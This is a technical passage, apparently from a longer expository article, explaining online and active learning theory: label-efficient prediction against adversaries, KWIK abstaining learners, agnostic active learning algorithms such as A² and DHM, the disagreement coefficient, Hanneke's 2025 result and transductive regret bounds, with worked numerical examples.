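| Rounds | True label | Mistakes of the rule at 0.4 | Mistakes of the rule at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
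| 1 to 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 900 |
| Total | | 100 | 900 |

The CAL algorithm requests the first label and discards the rule at 0.4. The one remaining rule has nothing to disagree with, so CAL never requests another label. It then makes at least 900 mistakes, for a regret of at least 800. A learner that waited for 100 labels before discarding a rule would do no better. If the examples were independent, 100 wins out of 100 would be overwhelming evidence for the rule at 0.6, but here the adversary has put that rule's good rounds first. If the learner saw every label, multiplicative weights would keep the regret below 19.

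If the learner checks labels on a fixed schedule, an adversary that knows the schedule can still fool it. Suppose the learner requests the label in every tenth round, and the adversary sets the label to 0 in those rounds and to 1 in all the others. The rule at 0.6 is then right on all 100 requested labels and wrong in the other 900 rounds. *Active Learning* notes more generally that when the queried examples are unlike the rest, the rule that does badly on them may be the best in the class. The learner has to keep the adversary from knowing which rounds it will check.

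### Buying labels at random

*Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) determines, up to a constant factor, the lowest regret achievable with a fixed number of labels. Its learner tosses a biased coin to decide when to request a label. The version in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, for N rules, T rounds and about m label requests, changes multiplicative weights in two ways.

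1. After predicting, the learner buys the label with probability q = m/T, whatever the example is. Without a purchase, it leaves the weights alone.
2. After a purchase, it multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by e^(−η/q) instead of e^(−η), with a learning rate of η = √(2m ln N)/T.

Dividing by q is called *importance weighting*. If the learner buys one label in 100, it sees about one in 100 of each rule's mistakes, so it counts each mistake it sees as 100. If a rule makes 30,000 mistakes in a million rounds, the learner sees about 300 of them and estimates the total at about 30,000. The estimate is typically off by about 1,700, but it is right on average. The adversary cannot bias the estimate because it must fix each label before the learner tosses the coin.

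The expected regret is at most

T·√(2 ln N / m).

The proof tracks the total weight of the rules, as it does when the learner sees every label. The only new difficulty is that the loss estimates fluctuate. In each round, a wrong rule's estimated loss is 1/q with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its square averages 1/q instead of 1. The regret bound is therefore (ln N)/η + Tη/(2q), and the chosen η makes the two terms equal.

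For 1,024 rules and a million rounds, the bound works out as follows.

| Labels bought | Regret at most | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 117,700 | 11.8% |
| 10,000 | 37,200 | 3.7% |
| 100,000 | 11,800 | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,700 | 0.4% |

Dividing the bound by T gives an average regret of at most √(2 ln N / m), which does not depend on the number of rounds. The number of requested labels, m, plays the role that sample size plays with independent examples. In the two-rule sequence above, requesting 100 labels at random limits the expected regret to 118, compared with 800 for the fixed schedule.

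The method also covers infinite classes with a finite Littlestone dimension L. The experts that Ben-David and colleagues constructed for such classes compute their predictions from the examples alone, so they can still predict when labels are hidden. There are roughly T^L of these experts, so about L ln T replaces ln N in the bound. The VC dimension cannot replace L here, because a learner that requests every label is playing the free-label game, where the binary-search attack defeats it.

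*Prediction Learning and Games* proves that average regret can fall to zero if the number of labels grows faster than log₂T·log₂log₂T, which is only about 86 at a million rounds. But this result is asymptotic. With 86 labels and 1,024 rules, the bound above still allows a regret of 40% of the rounds.

### Why better-chosen questions don't lower the worst case

The learner flips a coin to decide whether to request each label, without regard to the example, the weights or anything else it has learned. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no other way of choosing m labels can improve the worst case by more than a constant factor.

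The proof for two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", runs as follows. The adversary secretly tosses a fair coin to decide which rule will be slightly better. It then draws each label independently, giving the better rule's answer with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε = 1/(4√m). A learner with 10,000 labels, for example, has to distinguish a coin that lands heads 50.25% of the time from one that does so 49.75% of the time. With at most m labels, the learner's belief about which rule is better is wrong with probability at least 0.28. In each round, following the wrong rule raises the chance of a mistake by 2ε. Over T rounds, the regret is at least

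T × 2ε × 0.28 = 0.14·T/√m.

Choosing which labels to request cannot help, because every label provides equally weak evidence. For N rules, a similar construction with log₂N separate coins gives a lower bound of 0.038·T·√(log₂N / m). The upper bound is about 30 times as large, so a better method might still improve on it by a constant factor of up to about 30.

This lower bound does not by itself show any harm from adversarial examples, because the hard sequence consists of independent draws. It applies when the best rule is barely better than guessing. The strong adversary does its additional damage when the best rule is nearly perfect. If that rule makes M* mistakes, the random-purchase method has a regret of order

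√(T·M*·ln(NT)/m) + T·ln(NT)/m.

When M* = 0, the average regret shrinks like 1/m, up to the logarithmic factor, and Helmbold and Panizza's blocks show that it cannot shrink faster in general. For thresholds with independent examples and no noise, the average regret can shrink exponentially in m.

If each label counts as much as a mistake, the learner should choose the number of labels, m, to minimize m + T·√(2 ln N / m), where the second term bounds its regret. The best m is of order T^(2/3). For 1,024 rules and a million rounds, the learner should request about 15,000 labels, and its regret could be up to about 30,000. The sum of labels and regret grows like T^(2/3), whereas the total grows only like √T when labels don't count.

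A learner can still save labels when the data happen to be easy. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, by Castro, Hellström and van Erven, gives a method that adjusts the probability of requesting a label from round to round. In the worst case, the method requests a number of labels proportional to the number of rounds, T, and its regret is of the same order as that of a learner that sees every label. When one expert is clearly better than the rest on average, about √T labels are enough. In simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, the method had slightly more regret than a learner that saw every label, but it requested far fewer than 50,000 labels.

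### Learners that answer "I don't know"

A learner with low average regret can still make a disastrous mistake. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that must avoid mistakes but may decline to answer. In this framework, called KWIK, the adversary picks a target function from the class and then picks the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts the target's value or answers "I don't know" and is shown the value. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The goal is to bound the number of "I don't know" answers for every sequence of inputs.

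For a finite class without noise, the learner can answer only when all surviving rules agree. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so the learner needs at most |H| − 1 of these responses. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. One patron starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible guest lists but only 380 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner needs to say "I don't know" at most 379 times.

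A limit of |H| − 1 is weak for a large class, but sometimes no learner can do much better. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) considers a problem in which exactly one n-bit string has the positive label. A KWIK learner may need 2^n − 1 examples before it is sure, which is 1,048,575 for 20 bits. KWIK learners can also struggle with *conjunctions*, rules that give label 1 when all the features on some list are present. Li and colleagues note that a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes for n features, while a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million "I don't know" answers.

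Much of this difficulty comes from the ban on mistakes. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case where a mistake carries an infinite penalty, and mentions a relaxed version by Sayedi and colleagues that permits a fixed number of mistakes. If the learner sees the true label after every prediction and is allowed one mistake, it can learn the one-point rules without ever saying "I don't know".

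A learner has to say "I don't know" far less often when the target function is linear. Suppose the cost of a road is an unknown weighted sum of three features. A learner that has seen a cost of 3 for the features (1, 1, 1) and a cost of 1 for (1, 0, 0) can subtract one from the other and be certain that (0, 1, 1) costs 2. It has to say "I don't know" about (0, 0, 1), because no linear combination of the earlier examples produces it. With d features, this can happen at most d times, no matter who chooses the examples.

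### What a model of the noise restores

This method still works with random labels if the learner knows what form the randomness takes. Suppose the adversary still chooses every example, but an example with features x gets label 1 with probability p(x), where p is a linear function of the d features. The learner can then estimate p by averaging over repeated measurements, and Li and colleagues bound the number of "I don't know" answers by order d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors.

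This is enough to restore a large saving in labels for classification. The best prediction is 1 when p(x) is above 1/2 and 0 when it is below. If p(x) is never within γ of 1/2, a learner that estimates p to within γ always picks the better label when it answers. It needs on the order of d³/γ⁴ labels, however long the game lasts. With three features (d = 3) and γ = 0.25, that is about 7,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

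The binary-search attack fails under this assumption because p changes gradually. The attack needs examples that are ever closer together but have clearly different labels, which a linear p with a gap around 1/2 does not allow. Without the gap, the learner may need many labels for examples near the boundary, but predicting the less likely label there barely raises the chance of a mistake. When p(x) = 0.51, predicting 0 instead of 1 raises it only from 0.49 to 0.51.

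Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan analysed selective sampling under a linear noise model of this kind in 2012. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues cite this analysis in their AI safety research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, as a form of active learning that does not require independent examples. But they say they do not see how to apply it to their own problem of detecting when the training data leave the right answer ambiguous. They want guarantees that a system will eventually make no significant mistakes, even when its hypotheses are too simple to describe the world.

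### When the model is only approximately right

KWIK guarantees accuracy only if the target is in the class. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes this requirement by letting the target differ from the best function in the class by a limited amount. It finds that learning can then become substantially slower, even in simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed may be exponential in the dimension even when the class is linear.

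One-point rules, which equal 1 at one example and 0 at all the others, explain how this can happen. A space with many dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. With 2,000 dimensions, one can choose over 400 million unit vectors such that the inner product x·y of any two is between −0.2 and 0.2. Let these vectors be the possible examples, and suppose the target is the one-point rule that equals 1 at v. The linear function v·x matches this target to within 0.2, because it equals 1 at v and is within 0.2 of zero at every other example.

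The adversary presents the vectors one by one, each with value 0. If the target were exactly linear, the learner could determine every value with 2,000 questions. But with an allowed discrepancy of 0.2, the next value could still be 0 or 1, however many zeros the learner has seen. A learner whose predictions must be off by less than 0.5 therefore has to say "I don't know" at every vector, over 400 million times.

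## Independent examples: agnostic active learning works again

An IID adversary draws every example independently from the same distribution, so the labels a learner requests early are a representative sample of later ones.

In the earlier game with thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6, the adversary fooled the learner by putting the worse rule's hundred good rounds first. Suppose instead that each label at 0.5 is an independent draw that equals 1 with probability 0.9. The chance that the first hundred are all 0 is 1 in 10^100. So the learner can safely drop a rule that has been wrong a hundred times in a row at 0.5, even though the rule it keeps also makes mistakes.

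An active learner still has to be careful, because the best rule overall may do badly on the examples the learner asks about. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, call this the main challenge of the agnostic case. Their algorithm A² (for "Agnostic Active") was the first active learner with a proof that it works under arbitrary noise.

### A²: eliminating rules with confidence bounds

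A² keeps a set of surviving rules, which at first is all of H, and works in rounds.

1. Draw unlabelled examples, skip those outside the current disagreement region, and buy the labels of the rest.
2. For every surviving rule, compute a lower and an upper bound on its error inside the region. The bounds must be wide enough that all of them hold at once with high probability.
3. Eliminate every rule whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound.
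4. If the region still has more than half the probability it had at the start of the round, buy more labels and repeat steps 2 and 3. Otherwise begin a new round in the smaller region.
5. Stop when the region's probability, multiplied by the gap between the smallest upper bound and the smallest lower bound, is at most ε. Return the rule with the smallest upper bound.

Skipping examples outside the region does no harm, because the surviving rules all agree on those examples and so make the same mistakes on them. The survivor with the lowest error inside the region therefore also has the lowest error overall. Step 3 never eliminates that rule as long as the bounds hold, because its lower bound is at most its true error, and every other survivor's upper bound is at least that high.

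Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, the best cut-off is 0.5, and each label is flipped with probability 0.05, whatever x is. A cut-off at distance r from 0.5 then has an error of 0.05 + 0.9r. Suppose also that the learner requests enough labels in each round for error bounds of ±0.1, and that the errors in the sample match the true ones. In round 1, the learner keeps a cut-off if 0.9r is at most 0.2, which means r is at most 0.222. For a target of ε = 0.01, the search runs as follows.

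| Round | Labels come from | Cut-offs that survive | Region's probability × gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.278 to 0.722 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.278 to 0.722 | 0.401 to 0.599 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.401 to 0.599 | 0.456 to 0.544 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.456 to 0.544 | 0.480 to 0.520 | 0.008 |

Each round needs the same number of labels and shrinks the region by the same factor, much like binary search. Reaching the same guarantee with labels from the whole interval would require bounds 20 times as tight, and so about 400 times as many labels as one round.

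A² never measures how often its final rule is wrong outside the region, because it doesn't need to. As Balcan and colleagues point out, it can therefore choose a nearly optimal rule with fewer labels than are needed to measure that rule's error to within ε.

A² also provably never needs much more than twice as many labels as a passive learner that uses the same kind of bounds. Each time the region halves, errors inside it matter half as much, so the learner can tolerate bounds twice as wide, which need at most half as many labels. If the first round takes N labels, the total is at most N + N/2 + N/4 + …, which stays below 2N.

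These results are about growth rates, and the bounds themselves are very loose. For example, the paper's VC bound requires about 20,000 labels to get within ±0.1 for thresholds with 95% confidence.

### Noise near the cut-off

The table assumes that the noise is the same everywhere. An IID adversary can choose a harder distribution with the same best error, ν = 0.05, by making every label between 0.45 and 0.55 a fair coin toss and leaving all the others correct. As the search narrows around 0.5, the best rule's error inside the region still being searched rises from 5% towards 50%. If that region has probability Z, the error inside it can be as high as ν/Z.

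So A² can keep halving the region's probability with few labels only until that probability is of the same order as ν. Here the noisy stretch has probability 2ν = 0.1. To keep the overall excess error to at most 0.01, the learner has to compare errors inside the stretch to within 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, which takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 labels. In general, an excess error of at most ε takes on the order of ν²/ε² labels.

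Balcan and colleagues prove bounds for thresholds that hold for any distribution of the examples. If ν is below ε/16, the learner needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels, up to a factor that grows much more slowly. If ν is above ε, it needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. The exponential saving remains only when the noise is small compared with the accuracy the learner wants.

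### Leaving the bookkeeping to an ordinary learner

A² is hard to run for most classes because it must track the surviving rules and the region where they disagree. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) replaces both tasks with calls to a supervised learner, a program that fits a rule to labelled data. The algorithm, often called DHM, keeps a list of labels it has requested and a list of labels it has inferred. For each new example x, it does the following.

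1. Find the rule that labels x as 1, agrees with every inferred label and makes the fewest mistakes on the bought labels.
2. Do the same with x labelled as 0.
3. If one of these rules has a much higher error than the other on the two lists together, infer that the best rule in H gives x the other rule's label. Record that label without buying it.
4. If the errors are close, buy the label.

If no rule satisfies the conditions for one of the two labels, the algorithm infers the other label at once.

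In the same uniform example, the best cut-off is 0.5 and the noise is 5%. A rule that labels 0.9 as 0 must also label everything from 0.5 to 0.9 as 0, so its error is 0.36 higher than the best rule's. With the margin that Dasgupta and colleagues use for step 3, the learner can infer the label of 0.9 after about 1,500 examples. For 0.51, the difference in error is only 0.009, so the learner keeps requesting labels there for much longer.

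The comparison in step 3 is valid even though the two lists together are not an independent sample, since the learner chose which labels to request and inferred the others. Both rules agree with every inferred label, so they make the same mistakes on those examples whatever the true labels are. The difference between their mistake counts is therefore exactly what it would be if the learner had requested every label, and that full sample is independent. Standard bounds apply to the difference even though neither rule's own error is known.

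Dasgupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on streams of 10,000 examples. For thresholds, when random noise flipped labels at the same rate everywhere, the number of labels requested was exponentially smaller than the number of examples. When the noise was concentrated near the cut-off, it was only polynomially smaller. They also tried rules that give label 1 inside an interval. In one run, with a true interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and 10% noise, the learner requested 2,141 labels. The early requests were spread across the whole range, and later ones gathered around 0.4 and 0.6.

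The method needs a supervised learner that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes, and finding that rule is computationally intractable for many classes. With this method, agnostic active learning is about as hard computationally as agnostic passive learning.

### The disagreement coefficient

How many labels these algorithms save depends on how fast the disagreement region shrinks as they eliminate bad rules. In 2007, Hanneke introduced the *disagreement coefficient* θ to measure this in an analysis of A².

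Let h* be the best rule, and let the distance between two rules be the probability that they disagree on a random example. For a radius r, let P(r) be the probability that at least one rule within distance r of h* disagrees with h* on a random example. The coefficient θ is the largest value of P(r)/r over all r of at least ν + ε.

For thresholds under the uniform distribution, if h* has its cut-off at 0.5, the rules within distance r of it are those with cut-offs between 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r. For nearly every example in that interval, at least one of these rules disagrees with h*. The interval has probability 2r, so the ratio is 2r/r and θ = 2. Halving the distance of the surviving rules from the best one halves the region of disagreement.

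The million one-point rules, by contrast, can give the largest possible θ. Suppose the examples are equally likely and h* is the base rule, which labels them all 0. Every rule is within a millionth of h*, but on each example some rule disagrees with it. The probability is therefore 1 at every radius, so θ = 1/(ν + ε).

DHM needs on the order of

θ·d·(log²(1/ε) + ν²/ε²)

labels, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier analysis of A² had θ² in place of θ. For straight-line boundaries through the centre of a d-dimensional sphere, with examples uniform on its surface, θ is of order √d, so the improvement lowers the dependence on dimension from d² to d^1.5.

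With ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, ν²/ε² is 25. Multiplying by θ gives 50 for thresholds, where θ is 2, and about 420 for the one-point rules, where θ is about 17. The corresponding figure for a passive learner is ν/ε² = 500, so a large θ cancels most of the saving. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* that most agnostic algorithms query at random from the disagreement region, and θ describes how well that strategy works.

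### Weighting the labels instead

A² and DHM both count mistakes, but many practical learners minimize a graded loss that depends on how confident a prediction was. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) extends agnostic active learning to such losses. It uses the same importance weighting as the random-purchase method for adversarial streams, except that the probability p of buying a label depends on the example.

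The algorithm sets p to the largest difference between any two surviving rules' losses on x, using whichever label makes that difference larger. If the difference is 0.1, it requests the label with probability 0.1 and counts each label it receives as ten. If the surviving rules all make the same prediction, it never requests the label. When the loss counts mistakes, p is always 0 or 1, and the algorithm requests every label inside the disagreement region.

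Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if p never falls below some positive minimum, the learner converges to the best rule in H for any distribution. Earlier methods such as CAL don't have this property.

The guarantee for graded losses is weaker than DHM's. With a bounded disagreement coefficient, DHM requests on the order of νT + d·log²T labels from a stream of T examples. For the weighted method, the last term is roughly √(dT), which grows much faster.

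In an experiment on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s, the weighted method performed about as well as a learner that saw all 2,000 training labels, but requested fewer than a third of them. A simpler version, which took its probabilities from the disagreement among ten decision trees, matched passive learning with 65.6% of the labels.

*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) combines the weights with a test like DHM's, so the learner no longer has to maintain a set of survivors. It also points out that the weighted sample gives unbiased error estimates for rules outside the class the learner used. This makes weighted labels easier to reuse if someone later switches to a different kind of model.

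### Why ν²/ε² is a floor

Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that, for some distributions, every active learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised this lower bound to d·ν²/ε² with the following construction, shown here for ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01.

1. Take d points that H can label in every possible way. One easy point gets 86% of the probability and always has label 1. The other d − 1 points share the remaining 14%.
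2. For each hard point, secretly toss a coin to decide whether its label is 1 with probability 0.643 or 0.357.

The best rule picks the likelier label everywhere, so its error is 0.14 × 0.357 = 0.05. A learner that picks the wrong label for a quarter of the hard points has an excess error of 0.25 × 0.14 × 0.286 = 0.01. To do better, it has to find the likelier label for most of the hard points. That label's probability is 0.143 above one half, so identifying it takes on the order of 1/0.143² ≈ 49 labels per point, however the learner chooses its queries.

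An active learner can spend all its labels on the hard points. A passive learner gets a hard point only 14% of the time, so it needs about seven times as many labels. In general, the hard points have a probability of order ν, and the passive learner needs on the order of d·ν/ε² labels. (The ratio is 7 here and 1/ν = 20 in the formulas because the formulas leave out constants.)

This lower bound permits saving a factor of about 1/ν. Nobody knew whether this was possible for every class, because every general upper bound had an extra factor such as θ. As late as June 2025, *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* summed up earlier research as showing that active learning cannot, in general, significantly outperform passive learning in the fully agnostic case.

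### Hanneke's 2025 theorem

In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke removed the extra factor. He characterized the optimal *leading term*, the part of the label count that dominates when ε is much smaller than ν, and gave an algorithm that achieves it. For every class, this term is smaller than the passive learner's by a factor proportional to ν. The leading terms for ν = 0.05, without constants, are as follows.

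| Allowed excess ε | Passive, d·ν/ε² | Active, d·ν²/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500d | 25d |
| 0.005 | 2,000d | 100d |
| 0.001 | 50,000d | 2,500d |

For a class with d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 250 labels instead of 5,000. The ratio stays at 20 however small ε becomes. Agnostic learners therefore always gain something, but they get the exponential saving of binary search only if ν is also small. If the best rule errs 40% of the time, the ratio is only 2.5, and the omitted constants could matter more than the saving.

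*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes the method as adaptively isolating "variance regions" while gradually pruning the class. The paper's own algorithm applies a similar idea to passive learning. It searches for two rules that both have nearly the lowest error but disagree on a large share of the examples. One of them is wrong wherever they disagree, and their errors are about equal, so each is wrong on about half of those examples. The algorithm sets these examples aside as a noisy region and repeats the search until it finds no such pair.

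Isolating a noisy region of this kind helps an active learner because the region is small. Two rules with errors of about 0.05 can disagree on at most about 10% of the examples. The learner can concentrate its labels in the region and needs to compare errors there only to within ε/(2ν), which gives the ν²/ε² term. On the remaining examples, any two good rules differ so rarely that comparing them takes fewer labels.

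The one-point rules show why this avoids the factor θ. On every example, at least one of them disagrees with the best rule, so A² and DHM treat every example as uncertain. But any two of them disagree on at most two examples out of a million, so there is no pair to isolate.

"Always" in the paper's title refers to the leading term, which vanishes when ν = 0. The one-point rules can still require on the order of 1/ε labels in that case, as many as passive learning. An adversary can force this by spreading the probability over about 1/ε examples and hiding a single label of 1 among them. At ε = 0.01, this is about 100 labels, more than the 25 in the leading term for d = 1 but fewer than 500. A class's *star number* measures this difficulty. It is the largest number of points for which some rule has, for each point, a neighbour in H that differs from it only at that point. According to *Minimax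 Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), active learning clearly improves on passive learning in realizable problems when the star number is much smaller than d/ε; for thresholds, the star number is 2.

### Corrupted labels

Balcan and colleagues make no assumption about where the noise comes from, so their guarantee covers some deliberate falsification. If an adversary corrupts a fraction κ of the labels by a fixed rule that depends only on the example and its true label, the corrupted examples are still independent draws from one distribution, so the algorithms work on them unchanged.

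The goal is low error on the true labels. Corruption changes any rule's error by at most κ, so a rule within ε of the best on the corrupted labels is within ε + 2κ of the best on the true ones. With κ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, its error exceeds the best by at most 0.05. The best rule's error on the corrupted labels may also rise from 0.05 to 0.07, which increases the leading term from 25d to 49d.

More labels can't remove the loss caused by κ. Suppose two good thresholds disagree only on a stretch with 4% of the probability, where the true labels are either all 0 or all 1. The adversary can flip half of those labels at random, which corrupts 2% of all labels and makes the stretch look like coin tosses in both cases. The learner then has to guess which threshold is right, and a wrong guess increases its error rate by 0.04.

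An adversary that can time its corruption does more harm to an active learner than to a passive one. Suppose it may falsify 100 labels in a stream of 10,000 independent examples. If a passive learner uses the whole stream, each rule's measured error shifts by at most 0.01. But the first 100 labels an active learner requests may all be false, and if it eliminates rules based on them, it can permanently discard the best one.

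If the learner knows that at most K labels will be false, it can protect itself by eliminating a rule only when that rule has made 2K more mistakes than another, beyond the gap that chance could explain. Each false label changes the difference between two rules' mistake counts by at most 2, so K false labels can't make the learner eliminate the best rule. For K = 100, the required gap grows by 200 mistakes, so the learner has to request at least 200 extra labels before it can eliminate any rule.

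### What independence does not cover

All the label savings in this setting depend on the distribution never changing. Once A² has narrowed the cut-off to between 0.48 and 0.52, it requests no labels outside that interval, so it would never detect the change if readings of 0.8 began to have label 0.

The source of examples must also not react to the learner, or the much worse lower bounds for adversarial streams apply.

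The guarantees also do not cover any particular example, because ε limits an average. An excess error of 0.01 allows 10,000 extra mistakes in a million examples, and all of them may be on the same kind of example. If one example in 10,000 is of some rare type, getting every one of them wrong adds only 0.0001 to a rule's error. A learner that requests labels for 1,000 random examples has about a 90% chance of never seeing that type.

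## Examples fixed and shown in advance: transductive learning

The transductive adversary can choose any examples and need not draw them from a distribution, but it must show the learner the whole list before revealing the first label. Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour introduced this game in the 1990s to find out how much harm an adversary can do through the labels alone.

### From a list of examples to a list of labellings

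A finite VC dimension is enough for low regret in this game. The proof has three steps.

1. The learner reads the n examples before play starts.
2. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the rules in H label these examples in at most (en/d)^d ways. Rules that produce the same labelling make the same mistakes on this list, so the learner keeps one rule for each labelling.
3. The learner runs multiplicative weights on the rules it kept.

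Multiplicative weights has a regret of at most √(T ln N / 2) with N rules, so the regret here is at most

√(n·d·ln(en/d) / 2).

Thresholds can label 1,000 distinct examples in only 1,001 ways, which limits the regret to about 59, whereas the strong adversary forces a regret of 500. With d = 10 and a million examples, the regret bound is about 7,900, or 0.8% of rounds. The adversary may still choose each label based on the learner's earlier predictions, because the bound for multiplicative weights holds for every sequence of labels.

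The available labellings are fixed before the first coin toss, unlike in the binary-search attack. If the adversary prepared a binary-search sequence and showed it to the learner in advance, the learner could read the labels off the list. The sequence 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 goes up after the first point and down after the second, so the first label was 0 and the second was 1.

The learner doesn't need to know the order of the examples, since each labelling of the set gives an answer for whichever example comes next. Hanneke and colleagues note that researchers use "transductive" both when the learner knows the sequence and when it knows only the set. The set can also be much larger than the number of examples the learner will see. Suppose the learner knows only that its 1,000 examples will come from a catalogue of a million numbers. Thresholds label the catalogue in 1,000,001 ways, so the regret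 is at most 83, even if the adversary picks from the catalogue round by round. The same calculation with a catalogue of 2^64 numbers gives the bound of 149 for 64-bit thresholds.

Hanneke and colleagues also proved that no learner can do much better in general. The adversary can take d points that H labels in every possible way, list each of them n/d times, and toss a coin for every label. The calculation that gave √(LT/8) for a shattered tree then gives a lower bound of √(dn/8) on the regret, which is about 11 for thresholds and 1,000 examples. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of order √(log(n/d)). If d is infinite, the regret grows in proportion to n.

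### Buying labels from a fixed pool

If labels cost money, a learner with the whole list can buy labels for a few examples and then label the rest itself. Researchers call the list a *pool* and this way of learning *pool-based sampling*.

The learner can pick m examples from the pool at random, request their labels, and choose the rule with the fewest mistakes on them. The sample represents the pool because the learner draws it at random, even though an adversary may have chosen the pool. The guarantee for independent examples therefore applies, with error measured on the pool. On the order of d/ε² labels are enough to find a rule whose error is within ε of the best rule's.

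By the counting argument for thresholds, 14,000 labels from a pool of a million examples are enough to bring the learner within 0.05 of the best threshold's error, with 95% confidence. For a pool of a billion, 19,500 are enough. The finer argument mentioned earlier removes the dependence on pool size. Agnostic active learners such as A² also work here, because they can draw unlabelled examples from the pool at random and request only the labels they want. Binary search works too if some threshold fits the whole pool.

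All of this requires the adversary to fix the pool's labels before the learner draws its sample. Otherwise the adversary could label every sampled example 0 and every other example 1, and the rule "always 0" would make no errors on the sample but be wrong on the rest of the pool.

A learner that has to answer in order, like the airport that must staff each day as it comes, can apply the random-purchase method for adversarial streams to the labellings of its list. With T examples, N labellings and m labels, the method's regret is at most T·√(2 ln N / m). For 1,000 examples and 1,001 labellings, 500 labels limit the regret to about 166, and 100 labels to about 372. On a list of a million examples, 10,000 labels limit it to 5.3% of rounds.

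The counting argument for the pool gives the same average regret, √(2 ln N / m), apart from a term for the confidence level. So in the worst case, these bounds are no weaker for a learner that has to answer in order. But such a learner can't start with the middle example, so it can't benefit from binary search on easier problems.

Both methods fail if later examples can depend on which labels the learner bought. Suppose the purchased labels place the best cut-off somewhere between 0.48 and 0.49. An adversary that knows this can choose every later example from that interval. The sample still represents the old pool, but it doesn't show how to label the new examples. Random purchasing fails because the learner no longer has a finite list of labellings to keep estimates for, although the estimates of each rule's mistakes remain right on average whatever examples arrive. With real-valued cut-offs,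 the learner again faces the game in which even a learner that buys every label has a regret of T/2.

### Three possible growth rates

Hanneke and colleagues showed that when some rule in H is always right, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow in only three ways.

| VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Mistakes on n examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Infinite | n |
| Finite | Infinite | Of order log n |
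| Finite | Finite | At most a constant, which is no larger than L |

These counts are for deterministic learners. In the first row, the adversary lists n points that H can label in every possible way, then contradicts each prediction.

In the second row, the learner can use the *halving algorithm*, which predicts the label that most of the remaining labellings give. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining labellings, so the learner makes at most log₂N mistakes, which is ten for thresholds on 1,023 examples.

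The adversary can force all ten mistakes. It numbers the examples from smallest to largest and lists them level by level: number 512, then 256 and 768, then 128, 384, 640 and 896, and so on. If number 512 gets label 1, every threshold that fits also gives 768 label 1, but 256 can still get either label. Each of the ten levels contains exactly one example that can still get either label, and the adversary contradicts the learner's prediction there. A learner that has to predict all 1,023 labels in this order therefore makes ten mistakes, which is also the number of labels that binary search would need.

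Thresholds are typical of the second row. By a theorem from mathematical logic, any class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long threshold patterns, meaning k examples and k rules such that the first rule gives label 1 to the first example only, the second rule to the first two, and so on. The adversary can list those examples level by level too, so it can force at least about log₂n mistakes for every class in the second row.

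In agnostic problems, the regret is of order √n in both the second and third rows, except that the known upper bound for the second row has an extra factor of √(log n).

### What the list is worth when L is finite

The constant in the third row depends on the class. If H contains every labelling of L points and nothing else, the adversary can list those points and force L mistakes, as many as it could force without showing the list. Chase and colleagues showed that the adversary can force at least on the order of √L mistakes for every class of Littlestone dimension L, and that for every L there is a class for which it can force no more than that. For L = 10,000, seeing the examples in advance could reduce the mistakes from 10,000 to the order of 100, but no further. Previously, the best general lower bound was of order log L, and the largest known reduction in mistakes was a third.

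To prove the lower bound, Chase and colleagues designed an adversary that starts with 2^L rules, one for each path through a shattered tree. It forces a mistake only if doing so keeps at least a fraction of about 1/2^√L of the remaining rules, and otherwise gives the majority's label. Without this threshold, the adversary could lose nearly all its rules at once. If all but one of them label an example 0 and the learner predicts 0, answering 1 would force a mistake but leave only one rule, so the adversary could never force another.

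The list has about 2^√L examples, arranged so that exactly one rule is left at the end. The rounds without a forced mistake eliminate so few rules that together they have little effect. The forced mistakes must therefore reduce the 2^L rules to one. Each divides the number of rules by at most about 2^√L, so this takes on the order of L/√L = √L mistakes.

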